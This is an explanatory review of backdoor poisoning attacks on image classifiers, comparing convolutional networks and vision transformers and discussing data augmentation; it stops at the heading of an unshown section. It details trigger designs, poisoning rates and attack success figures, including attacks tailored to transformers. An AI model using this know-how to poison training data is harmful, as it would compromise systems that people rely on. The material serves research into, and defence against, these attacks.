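# Backdoor attacks on convolutional and transformer image classifiers, and how data augmentation changes their success

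## Backdoor attacks, the two kinds of classifier, and data augmentation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "frog". It is built from a training set of many labeled pictures. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels. A backdoor attack exploits this dependence on the data. The attacker gets a few doctored pictures into the training set. They all share a small mark or distortion, called the trigger, and carry the label the attacker wants, called the target class. The finished classifier works normally on ordinary pictures, so its owner has no obvious reason to distrust it, but it returns the target class when the trigger appears.

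Researchers have studied these attacks since 2017, at first on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard design for image work. Vision transformers (ViTs), a newer design, have since become a common alternative, and published experiments conflict on whether one of the two is easier to backdoor. They also conflict on whether data augmentation weakens attacks. Most people who train classifiers use augmentation, the random cropping, flipping and blending of training images, to raise accuracy. It alters the doctored images along with the rest, so it could plausibly weaken an attack. These questions have some practical importance because many training sets now come from the open web, and *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites recent work showing that poisoning is a realistic concern for image collections as large as these.

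### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe the standard backdoor attack, which starts before training. The attacker picks a few natural images at random, applies the trigger to them, changes their labels to the target class and adds them to the training set. The victim, unaware of the change, then trains a classifier on the whole set in the usual way. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker applies the same trigger to a new image, and the classifier returns the target class.

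The middle step works because training corrects the weights most on examples the network gets wrong. For example, a picture of a truck might have a white square in the corner and the label "bird". Everything except the square suggests "truck", so the network gets the picture wrong at first. The square is the one feature that all such pictures share and that reliably goes with the label "bird", so relying on it is the easiest way to reduce the error. Training on pictures without the square does little to change how the network classifies them, so its ordinary accuracy hardly drops.

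What an attacker can do depends heavily on who trains the model. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack, assumes that a user hands training to a dishonest contractor. The contractor can doctor the data, change the training settings or even set the weights by hand, as long as the returned model passes the user's accuracy check. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know the network's design, can't see the other training images and can only add a small number of extra ones. Adding around 50 images to a face-recognition set of about 600,000 still produced the target answer on more than 90% of test images containing the trigger.

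The questions about architecture and augmentation apply mostly to this second, weaker threat model, where the victim chooses both and the attacker cannot change either. A contractor who controls the training can switch off any augmentation that interferes with the attack.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered:

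poisoning rate = altered training images ÷ all training images

Clean accuracy is the ordinary accuracy of the finished network on test images without the trigger:

clean accuracy = correctly classified clean test images ÷ all clean test images

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images, not already of the target class, that the network assigns to the target class. In the notation of Turner and colleagues, where f is the trained network, T(x) is the image x with the trigger applied, y is the true label and t is the target class:

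ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

A successful attack has a high ASR and a clean accuracy close to that of a network trained on untouched data. A low ASR is weak evidence of safety if clean accuracy has also collapsed, since a network that failed to learn the task may also have failed to learn the trigger.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images (5,000 per class) and 10,000 test images (1,000 per class). Suppose an attacker alters 500 training images, or 1% of the training set. If all 500 come from one class, they are also 10% of that class, and some papers report this second figure. A stated "10% poisoning rate" can therefore mean 500 images or 5,000. If the trained network classifies 9,300 of the 10,000 clean test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 93%. To measure the ASR, the experimenter sets aside the 1,000 test images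 that belong to the target class and adds the trigger to the other 9,000. If the network assigns the target label to 8,550 of these, the ASR is 8,550 ÷ 9,000, or 95%.

The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes those 1,000 images. This has little effect on a high ASR but can substantially raise a low one. A network with 93% accuracy and no backdoor would assign about a tenth of all CIFAR-10 test images to the target class, because a tenth of them belong there, so its ASR would be about 10%. With the target class excluded, its ASR would be about 1%. An ASR of 10% on CIFAR-10 may therefore indicate a weak backdoor or none at all, depending on the formula. Chen and colleagues were stricter in another respect, counting a prediction only when the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

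Attacks also differ in which images they are meant to work on. In an all-to-one attack, the trigger is meant to make the classifier label images of every class as the target class. In a source-specific attack, it is meant to work only on images of one chosen class, for example by making the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs. Experiments that compare architectures or augmentations usually use all-to-one attacks.

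### Dirty labels and clean labels

The truck labelled "bird" is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker alters images and relabels them as the target class. Anyone who looks at the data can see that the labels are wrong. Turner and colleagues planted 100 such images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each image fitted its label. The 300 worst fits, which one person could check in an afternoon, included about 20 of the planted images.

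A clean-label attack doesn't change any labels. The attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so a person checking the data sees birds labelled "bird". This is much harder, because the network can classify a bird with a white square by the bird alone, without learning to use the square. When Turner and colleagues tried the standard patch this way, only one of the ten possible target classes gave an ASR above 50%, even with a quarter of the target class altered. They solved the problem by slightly distorting the chosen images before adding the trigger, which made the birds harder to recognise, so the network relied on the trigger instead.

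Clean-label attacks were long thought to need many altered images. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) found that performance on handwritten digits dropped quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target digit's images, whereas 1–4% is enough when the attacker can relabel images. Some of that gap may come from different denominators, since 20% of one digit's images is only about 2% of the whole training set. Later work has greatly reduced the number needed. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports an ASR of up to 95.72% on CIFAR-10 from 20 altered images with correct labels, which is 0.04% of the whole set and 0.4% of the class.

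In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter only images of the target class. With c equally large classes, the poisoning rate therefore cannot exceed 1/c of the whole training set, a limit that does not apply to dirty-label attacks. The limit is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on a dataset with a hundred classes.

### The four standard triggers

Most of the comparisons use one or more of four triggers. One is a patch trigger, which covers only a small region of the image, and the other three cover the whole image.

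The patch comes from BadNets. Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of handwritten digits, and a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, and in every case the network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.9% of triggered images, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The traffic-sign network classified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the sticker as speed-limit signs. The trigger is now usually a 3×3 white square in the bottom right corner, which covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists this setting for the public benchmark, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) still uses it.

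Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture over the whole image. If x is the original image, k the overlay (a Hello Kitty cartoon, or random noise) and α a number between 0 and 1, the triggered image is

x′ = α·k + (1 − α)·x

BackdoorBench uses α = 0.2, so each pixel is one fifth cartoon and four fifths photograph. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker may prefer a faint overlay in the training set, where people might inspect the images, and a stronger one when triggering the backdoor, since ASR rises with α.

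SIG, the work of Barni and colleagues, adds a ripple of brightness. The value added to the pixel in row i and column j of an image with m columns is

v(i, j) = Δ·sin(2πjf/m)

Here Δ sets the strength of the ripple and f the number of waves across the picture. The value depends only on the column, so the pattern is soft vertical stripes. For traffic signs, the SIG paper uses Δ = 20, on a brightness scale up to 255, and f = 6. For handwritten digits, it uses a plain left-to-right ramp of brightness, which is easier for a network to detect against a dark background. SIG is the clean-label attack in the group, and the paper gives its poisoning rate as a share of the target class.

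WaNet (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps the image rather than adding anything to it. It starts from a coarse grid of small random shifts, smooths the grid into a displacement for every pixel, and uses that one fixed warp as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, Nguyen and Tran report a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an ASR of 99.55%. When they asked people to tell triggered images from untouched ones, people were wrong 28% of the time for WaNet, against less than 8% for the patch, Blended and SIG.

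WaNet does not quite fit the poisoning threat model, however, because Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker with full control of the training. They found that networks trained on warped images in the ordinary way learned to detect tiny pixel artefacts left by the resampling rather than the warp itself. To prevent this, they added a third kind of training image, warped at random and correctly labelled, so that only the one chosen warp would trigger the backdoor. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) accordingly classes BadNets, Blended and SIG as data poisoning, and WaNet as an attack that controls training. A study that implements WaNet by only adding warped images to the training set is testing a somewhat different attack.

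### How the two kinds of network process an image

A CNN processes an image by detecting small local patterns and combining them. It detects them with filters, which are small grids of weights, often 3×3 or 5×5. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that responds to a white square in the bottom right corner also responds to one in the top left. Between layers of filters, the network usually shrinks the maps by pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its average or maximum. Later filters work on these smaller maps, so each covers a larger part of the original image.

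Gu and colleagues used a small digit classifier that applies 16 filters of 5×5 to a 28×28 image, giving 16 maps of 24×24. Pooling reduces these to 12×12. A further 32 filters and a second round of pooling produce 32 maps of 4×4. Two final layers, in which every input connects to every output, turn these maps into ten scores, one per digit. Each cell in the 4×4 maps depends on a region of only 16×16 pixels, so only the final layers combine information from the whole image.

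Gu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside their networks. In the digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that seemed only to detect the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign network, where the sticker appears at many sizes and angles. However, groups of neurons in that network's last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. (These patches are part of the network's design and are unrelated to patch triggers.) The common ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. It flattens each patch into a list of 768 numbers, three colour values for each of 256 pixels, and multiplies the list by a matrix of learned weights to get a vector called a token. The token doesn't record where its patch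 came from, so the network adds a positional encoding, a vector specific to each location. It also puts an extra token at the front of the sequence, called the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in ViT-B/16, whose main operation is self-attention. For every token the layer computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

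weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) ÷ Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d)

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all tokens l. The new token i is the average of all the values v, taken with these weights. Several such operations run side by side in each layer. After the last layer the network discards everything but the class token and computes its answer from that.

Two differences between CNNs and ViTs are relevant to backdoors. A CNN combines information from opposite corners of an image only after several layers, whereas a ViT can combine information from any two patches from the first layer onwards. In a ViT, a small patch trigger changes only one or a few of the 196 tokens, so attention has to carry its effect to the class token, while an image-wide trigger changes all 196. These differences could equally well make ViTs more or less vulnerable than CNNs, so the experiments matter more than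 this reasoning.

### The architectures and datasets that recur

Among CNNs, VGG is a plain stack of 3×3 filters with pooling in between, and VGG-16 and VGG-19 are named for their number of layers. ResNet has shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes much deeper networks trainable. ResNet-18 and a variant called PreAct-ResNet-18 are the usual choice for small images. Among transformers, DeiT has essentially the same structure as ViT, but its training recipe gets good results from about a million images, while the first ViTs needed far more.

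Two other designs combine features of CNNs and transformers. Swin is a transformer that computes attention only inside small windows, shifts the windows from one layer to the next, and progressively merges neighbouring patches, so it processes an image from local to global much as a CNN does. ConvNeXt is a CNN with features borrowed from transformers, including larger filters (7×7) and a modern training recipe. These designs help to show whether a difference in vulnerability comes from attention itself or from something that usually accompanies it.

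The training regime also often differs between the two families. Experimenters may train a network from scratch (starting from random weights), fine-tune all the weights of a network pretrained on a large dataset, or freeze the body of the network (the backbone) and train only a new final layer. Chen and colleagues used two of these methods in 2017, training one face-recognition network from scratch and only the last layer of another. CNNs on small images are usually trained from scratch, while ViTs usually start from pretrained weights because they do poorly when trained from scratch on small datasets.

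The datasets differ mainly in image size and number of classes. The last column below gives 1% of the training set as a share of an average-sized class.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Usual image size | Training images | 1% of the set, as a share of one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | the same, in finer classes | 100 | 32×32 | 50,000 | 100% |
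| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 32×32 | about 39,000 | about 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | a reduced ImageNet | 200 | 64×64 | 100,000 | 200% |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs of all kinds | 1,000 | 224×224 | about 1.28 million | about 1,000% |

Poisoning rates are thus not directly comparable across datasets. A dirty-label attack at a rate of 1% adds a modest number of altered images to the target class on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it adds ten for every genuine image in the class.

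Trigger size raises a similar problem. Wu and colleagues compared the four smaller datasets at a poisoning rate of 5%. The patch trigger did worse on CIFAR-100 and GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, then did better again on Tiny ImageNet, where they had enlarged it. Blended was the steadiest of their attacks across datasets. ViTs add a further complication because experimenters often enlarge CIFAR images from 32×32 to 224×224 to suit the pretrained network. A 3×3 square applied before the enlargement grows to about 21×21 pixels and overlaps four of the ViT's patches, while one applied afterwards stays at 3×3 and covers a corner of a single patch.

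Most of the evidence comes from small datasets. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST (handwritten digits), while only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. They also found that most evaluations relied on dirty labels and simple visible patches. Their review covers papers on defences, not comparisons of architectures or augmentations, but the two literatures share much of their experimental setup.

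### Data augmentation

Augmentation makes random changes to the training images, and sometimes to their labels, during training. A network normally goes through its training set many times, and augmentation gives it a slightly different version of each image on each pass. This discourages it from memorising particular images and usually raises its accuracy on new ones. The victim applies these changes after the attacker has added the trigger, so they apply to the trigger too. Turner and colleagues noted that random crops and flips may obscure a trigger during training and so weaken the attack. Images are normally not augmented when the classifier is in use, so the attacker can then present the trigger intact. Some defences do alter images at that stage, but evidence about these test-time transformations does not carry over to augmentation. Augmentation can only affect backdoors that a network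 learns in training. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) instead planted backdoors in vision-language models, which handle images and text together, by editing the weights of finished models without any training.

The two oldest augmentations, the horizontal flip and the padded random crop, are used almost universally. A horizontal flip mirrors the image left to right, usually with probability one half. A padded random crop adds a border, typically 4 blank pixels on each side of a CIFAR image, and then cuts a window of the original size from a random position in the result. This shifts the image by up to 4 pixels in each direction and discards whatever falls outside the window. Experimenters sometimes use both even when they report results "without augmentation", so the phrase has to be checked in each paper.

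Cutout blanks out a square at a random position, often 16×16 pixels on CIFAR-10, which is up to a quarter of the image. RandAugment applies a few operations to each image, chosen at random from about fourteen, including rotation, shearing, shifts and changes of contrast, brightness or colour. All the chosen operations have the same strength, so the user sets only that strength and the number of operations. All four of these methods leave the image's label unchanged.

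Mixing augmentations combine two training images and their labels. For this purpose a label is a list of numbers, one per class, with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, so that it makes sense to speak of a label that is 70% frog and 30% truck. Mixup takes images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂ and averages them:

x′ = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

y′ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

The method draws λ, a number between 0 and 1, from a Beta(a, a) distribution for each mixture. When a = 1, all values are equally likely, and when a is small, most mixtures consist almost entirely of one image. The formula for x′ has the same form as the Blended trigger's, with a second training image in place of the attacker's overlay.

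CutMix cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills the hole with the same region of the other:

x′ = M ⊙ x₁ + (1 − M) ⊙ x₂

y′ = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

M is a mask with a 1 wherever the pixel comes from x₁ and a 0 inside the rectangle, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and λ is the share of pixels that come from x₁. If a 16×16 piece of a truck image replaces part of a 32×32 frog image, the piece makes up 256 of the 1,024 pixels, and the new label is 75% frog and 25% truck. The label depends only on the area of the piece, not on what the piece shows.

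The standard training recipes for DeiT, Swin and ConvNeXt combine RandAugment, mixup and CutMix, while those for ResNets on CIFAR-10 often use only flips and crops. Comparing networks trained with their usual recipes therefore changes the augmentation as well as the architecture.

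## The case that vision transformers are easier to backdoor than CNNs

Researchers who consider ViTs easier to backdoor usually attribute this to self-attention, which they argue lets the few patches containing the trigger dominate the prediction. The main evidence comes from Subramanya, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2024), whose paper *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* compares seven networks on ImageNet. Two transformers had average ASRs of nearly 60%, against about 40% for three CNNs. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2023) also found ViTs at least as vulnerable as CNNs. However, *You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) found transformers slightly more vulnerable to patch triggers and far less vulnerable to a very faint overlay. There is better evidence that attention strengthens an attack than that transformers in general are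 easier to backdoor than CNNs.

### How a few patches could dominate a prediction

The weights in self-attention depend on what the image contains. When a layer of ViT-B/16 updates the class token, it averages over 197 tokens (the 196 patches and the class token itself). If all of them matched the class token's query equally well, each would have a weight of about 0.5%. But the attention formula takes the exponential of each match score, so a modest lead turns into a large share. If one patch scores 5 higher than all the other tokens, its weight is

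e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 196) ≈ 148 ÷ 344 ≈ 43%

If one patch's attention score is 7 higher than each of the others, it gets about 85% of the attention weight. A trigger patch that matched the query this well would supply most of the weighted average, although it is only one of 196 patches.

Subramanya and colleagues contrast this with ResMLP, a network that also cuts the image into patches but has no attention. It mixes the patches with a plain layer of learned weights, called an MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron). The new value at position i is

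xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ·xⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j. These weights are the same for every image once training has ended, so a trigger cannot increase its own share. Subramanya and colleagues also suggest a second reason why transformers might be vulnerable. They think that transformer blocks may preserve low-level visual detail deep into the network, so that a small disturbance in the image still affects the final layer.

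*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* offers some support for the idea that attention carries the trigger to the class token. For each layer of a backdoored ViT, the experimenters averaged the difference between the network's activations on triggered images and on clean versions of the same images. They added this average to the activations of new clean images. With fixed trigger patterns, adding it to all the tokens produced the target class even in the earliest layers. Adding it to the class token alone generally did nothing in early layers, then became effective over two or three layers. For a patch trigger on DeiT-S, this change happened only in the last few layers. The trigger's effect therefore seems to stay in the patch tokens for much of the network and reach the class token late. The experiment included no CNNs, so it doesn't show whether ViTs are easier to backdoor.

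Attention could also work against the attacker. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), a study of networks that label every pixel of a street scene, argues that global interactions between tokens can weaken the signal of a small local trigger, because it may not consistently dominate attention across varied scenes. The study gives this as one reason ViT-B and DeiT are harder to backdoor reliably. Swin-T, which computes attention only within small windows, was about as vulnerable as the convolutional ConvNeXt-T. The attention formula is compatible with both accounts because the weights must add up to 1. A trigger with the highest score takes weight away from the rest of the image, but one with a middling score loses weight to higher-scoring tokens.

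### Seven networks on ImageNet

Subramanya and colleagues assumed a victim who adapts a pretrained network using data that an attacker has poisoned. Their attacks were source-specific. For each of ten randomly chosen pairs of classes, such as unicycle and partridge, they prepared 600 altered images meant to make the network label triggered images of the first class as the second. Those 600 images equal about 0.05% of the ImageNet training set, but nearly half the size of an average class. They added the images to the training data, froze the backbone and trained the final layer for ten epochs (passes through the data). They measured the ASR on validation images of the source class only.

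The three attacks were BadNets, WaNet and the hidden trigger attack. The last is a clean-label attack. The attacker slightly changes pictures of the target class (partridges, say) until the features a classifier computes from them resemble those of a unicycle with the trigger on it. The changed pictures still look like partridges. The trigger, a 30×30-pixel square, never appears in the training set, only in images given to the classifier once it is in use.

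The comparison also included CaiT, a deeper variant of DeiT with extra attention layers for the class token, and PatchConv, a convolutional network that uses attention only at the end, to combine its features.

| Network | Type | BadNets ASR (%) | Hidden trigger ASR (%) | WaNet ASR (%) | Average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | transformer | 68.7 | 81.6 | 29.3 | 59.9 |
| ViT-Base | transformer | 69.6 | 61.4 | 41.8 | 57.6 |
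| VGG16 | CNN | 63.0 | 55.0 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| ResNet18 | CNN | 56.2 | 41.8 | 26.0 | 41.3 |
| PatchConv | CNN with attention at the end | 46.2 | 38.4 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| ResNet50 | CNN | 52.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 39.8 |
| ResMLP | patches without attention | 27.0 | 23.2 | 27.8 | 26.0 |

The attack success rate averaged about 17 percentage points higher on the two transformers than on the three ordinary CNNs, but the gap varied a lot by attack. With BadNets, ViT-Base was only 7 points above VGG16. With WaNet, CaiT was slightly below ResNet50. The hidden trigger attack produced the clearest separation. No attack reduced a network's clean accuracy by more than two points.

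The results also varied between pairs of classes, partly because the ImageNet validation set has only 50 images per class. The supplement to *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* lists the hidden trigger results for each pair. ASR ranged from 32% to 84% for ViT-Base and from 6% to 60% for ResNet50. But all the networks were tested on the same ten pairs, and ViT-Base had a higher ASR than ResNet50 on nine of them and tied on the tenth. It had a higher ASR than ResNet18 on eight. So the choice of classes probably doesn't explain the difference between these particular networks for this attack.

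It is less clear that attention explains the difference. Because the backbones were frozen, no network could learn to attend to the trigger. The final layer could use only features that the backbone had learned from clean images, so the experiment measures how visible a trigger is in those features. The WaNet results also fit poorly with the idea that a few patches dominate, since WaNet alters every patch and ViT-Base still had the highest ASR. They fit better with the suggestion that transformers preserve low-level detail. To test roughly whether the trigger was visible in the features, Subramanya and colleagues pasted a patch on a random half of ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to detect it. Detection worked best with the ViT's features and less well with ResMLP's, in line with their ASRs, but VGG16 did not fit the pattern, and the researchers do not consider the test conclusive.

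A more serious objection is that the frozen backbones were pretrained differently. Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge that each architecture may have had its own training and augmentation strategy. They note that the transformers share a training framework and augmentation strategy, so comparisons among them give better evidence about architectural components. The 17-point gap between transformers and CNNs could therefore be partly an effect of pretraining. Separately, freezing the backbones may also affect the ranking.

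### Replacing self-attention

To test attention more directly, Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention layers of ViT-Small, a smaller version of the same transformer, with the MLP layers of ResMLP. They kept the class token, the positional encoding and the normalization, all of which ResMLP lacks or handles differently. They trained both versions from scratch on ImageNet before the attacks.

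| Measure | ViT-Small with self-attention (%) | ViT-Small with MLP layers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.2 | 72.7 |
| BadNets ASR | 69.0 | 54.4 |
| Hidden trigger ASR | 56.2 | 37.4 |
| WaNet ASR | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| Average ASR | 50.9 | 37.4 |

This is the best evidence that attention itself matters, since the ASR fell for all three attacks while the rest of the design stayed the same. The experiment compares mixing patches by attention with mixing them by fixed weights. Neither version uses convolution, so it does not isolate the difference between a transformer and a CNN. The modified network's average ASR of 37.4% is close to ResNet50's 39.8%, which may suggest that attention accounts for much of the gap, but ResNet50 was pretrained differently.

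The swap also lowered clean accuracy by 5.5 points, and a network that extracts all features less well might pick up the trigger less well too. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because clean accuracy predicts ASR poorly across the seven networks. PatchConv's clean accuracy was 82%, almost the same as CaiT's, but its average ASR was 20 points lower. ResMLP was slightly more accurate than ResNet50, and its ASR was 14 points lower. Still, the swap compares only one network of each kind, and the comparison would be more convincing if the two had equal accuracy.

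The supplement also reports a BadNets test on five pairs of classes, with the networks trained from scratch on the poisoned data. After 50 epochs the ASR was 98.4% for ViT-Small and 89.2% for ResMLP. With frozen backbones the figures were 69.0% and 27.0%, so the gap shrank from 42 points to 9. A network without attention can evidently learn a patch trigger quite well if all its weights are trained. Neither this test nor the supplement's tests of a Blended trigger (86.0% for ViT-Base, 62.0% for ResMLP) and of BadNets with five source classes (59.0% and 21.4%) included a CNN, so the claim about CNNs rests on the frozen-backbone comparison alone.

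Subramanya and colleagues also found that standard interpretation methods located the trigger better in the transformers they tested than in the CNNs. These methods produce a heat map showing which parts of the image most influenced a prediction, and the researchers measured how well the hottest region overlapped the square patch used in the hidden trigger attack. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the overlap was 0.66 for CaiT and 0.47 for ViT-Base, but only 0.19 for VGG16 and 0.04 for ResNet50. They then covered the hottest region with a black square and ran the classifier again. This cut the ASR from 61.4% to 16.4% for ViT-Base and from 81.6% to 31.0% for CaiT, but the ASR for ResNet50 did not fall (34.8% before, 37.2% after).

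These results fit the idea that a transformer's prediction can depend on a few patches. The CNN heat maps came from a different and perhaps worse method, but three separate methods all failed to find the trigger in ResNet18. With WaNet, which has no single region to cover, the same treatment only reduced ViT-Base's ASR from 41.8% to 36.0%. Although ViT-Base was easier to backdoor than the CNNs, it was also easier to protect, at least against a trigger of roughly known size. With the black square in use, it had a lower ASR than any of the three CNNs and lost only 2 points of clean accuracy, compared with 10 for ResNet50.

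Subramanya and colleagues also trained ViT-Base with the tokens from the most influential region left out. This lowered the ASR of the hidden trigger attack from 61.4% to 42.0% without covering any part of the image at test time. They attribute the drop to the network having to use larger parts of the image.

### Patch triggers and faint overlays

Yuan and colleagues compared two ResNets with two sizes of DeiT, mainly to test whether the kind of trigger matters. They fine-tuned the official ImageNet versions of all four networks for one epoch on data in which 10% of all images were poisoned. That is roughly 128,000 altered images, whereas Subramanya and colleagues used 600. The patch triggers were white squares. The image-wide trigger was a Hello Kitty overlay, blended at a strength α of 0.02 or 0.04 in training and 0.2 at test time.

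| Trigger | ResNet-18 ASR (%) | ResNet-50 ASR (%) | DeiT-T ASR (%) | DeiT-S ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 square, filling one patch | 91.5 | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.3 |
| 32×32 square, filling four patches | 93.5 | 95.7 | 97.5 | 98.8 |
| 16×16 square, straddling four patches | 92.4 | 94.6 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Overlay, α = 0.02 in training | 94.8 | 94.7 | 21.2 | 21.6 |
| Overlay, α = 0.04 in training | 99.2 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 94.8 |

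When the small square filled one of the transformer's patches, the DeiTs were 2 to 5 points more vulnerable than the ResNets. Moving the square by 8 pixels in each direction, so that it covered a quarter of each of four patches, removed this extra vulnerability. The move made almost no difference to the ResNets, which have no patch grid. Yuan and colleagues conclude that self-attention makes ViTs more sensitive to triggers that fill a patch, and their attention maps show attention shifting to these triggers but not to others. The effect of moving the square is good evidence that the grid matters, but weaker evidence that attention is the cause, because any network that divides images into patches, including ResMLP, might behave the same way.

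The patch differences are also small, with every network above 90%, and the overlay produced a much larger difference in the other direction. At α = 0.02 the backdoor mostly failed in the DeiTs and worked in the ResNets. But the attack also lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 69.1% to 58.7% and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 69.2%, which a victim would probably notice, while the DeiTs lost less than one point. Doubling the overlay's strength to 0.04 raised the attack's success rate on DeiT-S to 94.8%, so transformers can learn image-wide triggers if the triggers are strong enough. That is consistent with the 86.0% that Subramanya and colleagues measured for a Blended trigger on ViT-Base.

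Transformers were therefore more vulnerable to some patch triggers in both comparisons. The results for image-wide triggers were mixed, with ViT-Base having the highest ASR for WaNet and the DeiTs having the lowest for the overlay.

### Attacks designed for transformers

Several groups have built triggers specifically for transformers, often with success rates close to 100%. In most cases the attacker needs more than the ability to add images to the training set, so these results are not good evidence that transformers are generally weak.

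Yuan and colleagues' BadViT attack uses a patch computed to draw as much of the network's attention as possible, which requires access to the network's weights. Its advantage over an ordinary white patch is clearest at low poisoning rates. On DeiT-T, the white patch had an ASR of 94.2% when the attacker altered 2% of the training set, but only 0.02% when the attacker altered 1%. BadViT had an ASR of 100% at the 1% rate and 95.3% at 0.2%. So in this setting, DeiT-T's vulnerability at low poisoning rates depended on the tailored trigger.

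Ordinary triggers have also performed poorly at a 1% poisoning rate in other work. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that BadNets failed at that rate on two smaller ViTs, so it uses 10% instead. In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, some of the ViT-B/16 models with a 1% poisoning rate had ASRs of only 40–70%. These results are evidence against transformers being generally vulnerable to small amounts of poison. Small amounts can still work, though, since Subramanya and colleagues got 69.6% on ViT-Base from 600 images. Their attack was source-specific, and they trained only the final layer, for ten epochs and at a much higher learning rate (the size of each correction to the weights) than Yuan and colleagues used.

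At high poisoning rates, tailoring an attack to transformers adds little to the ASR. *Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) compared six attacks on DeiT-Base at a poisoning rate of 10%. An ordinary patch had an ASR of 96.0% and WaNet 93.8%, while the four transformer-specific attacks ranged from 97.4% to 99.97%. The highest was the paper's own attack, which hides a faint trigger in the regions that already receive the most attention. The paper describes general-purpose attacks as less effective on ViTs, which if anything is evidence against ViTs being the easier target. But its experiments included no CNN, and its attacker controls the whole training process.

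Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, claim that ViTs have another weakness, which is that a trigger planted in one position can also work in others. They trained networks with a trigger in one place and tested it across the image. In a small CNN on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked only in its original position, and the ASR averaged over all positions was about 10%, which may be no more than the rate for a network without a backdoor. In a ViT on ImageNet, a trigger planted at the centre had an average ASR over all 196 patches of 99.3% when it replaced the original pixels and 79.8% when it was faintly added to them. A follow-up with ResNet-18 on ImageNet gave averages of only 5.0% and 7.5%, but the ResNet triggers were smaller and sat in the top left corner. Corner positions were also less favourable in the ViT, where a faint trigger planted in that corner worked mainly along its own row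 and column.

Their later results suggest that this effect also depends on the trigger. When Liu and colleagues ran BadNets on ViT-Base with a patch-sized trigger, the ASR on ImageNet was 99.9% with the trigger in its original position but averaged 1.2% across all positions. On three smaller datasets, the average was between 11% and 15%. PASTA, which places its trigger in several positions during training and adjusts the trigger and the network together, averaged at least 97.7% on all four datasets. In the original position, it did about as well as the ordinary patch. Tailoring the trigger made it nearly invisible and effective almost anywhere in the image, but the attacker needs full control of the training. The main results for BadViT, PASTA and the attack by Wang and colleagues all come from transformers, so they don't show whether an equally well-tailored trigger would do as well on a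 CNN.

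## The case that transformers are harder to backdoor, or no different

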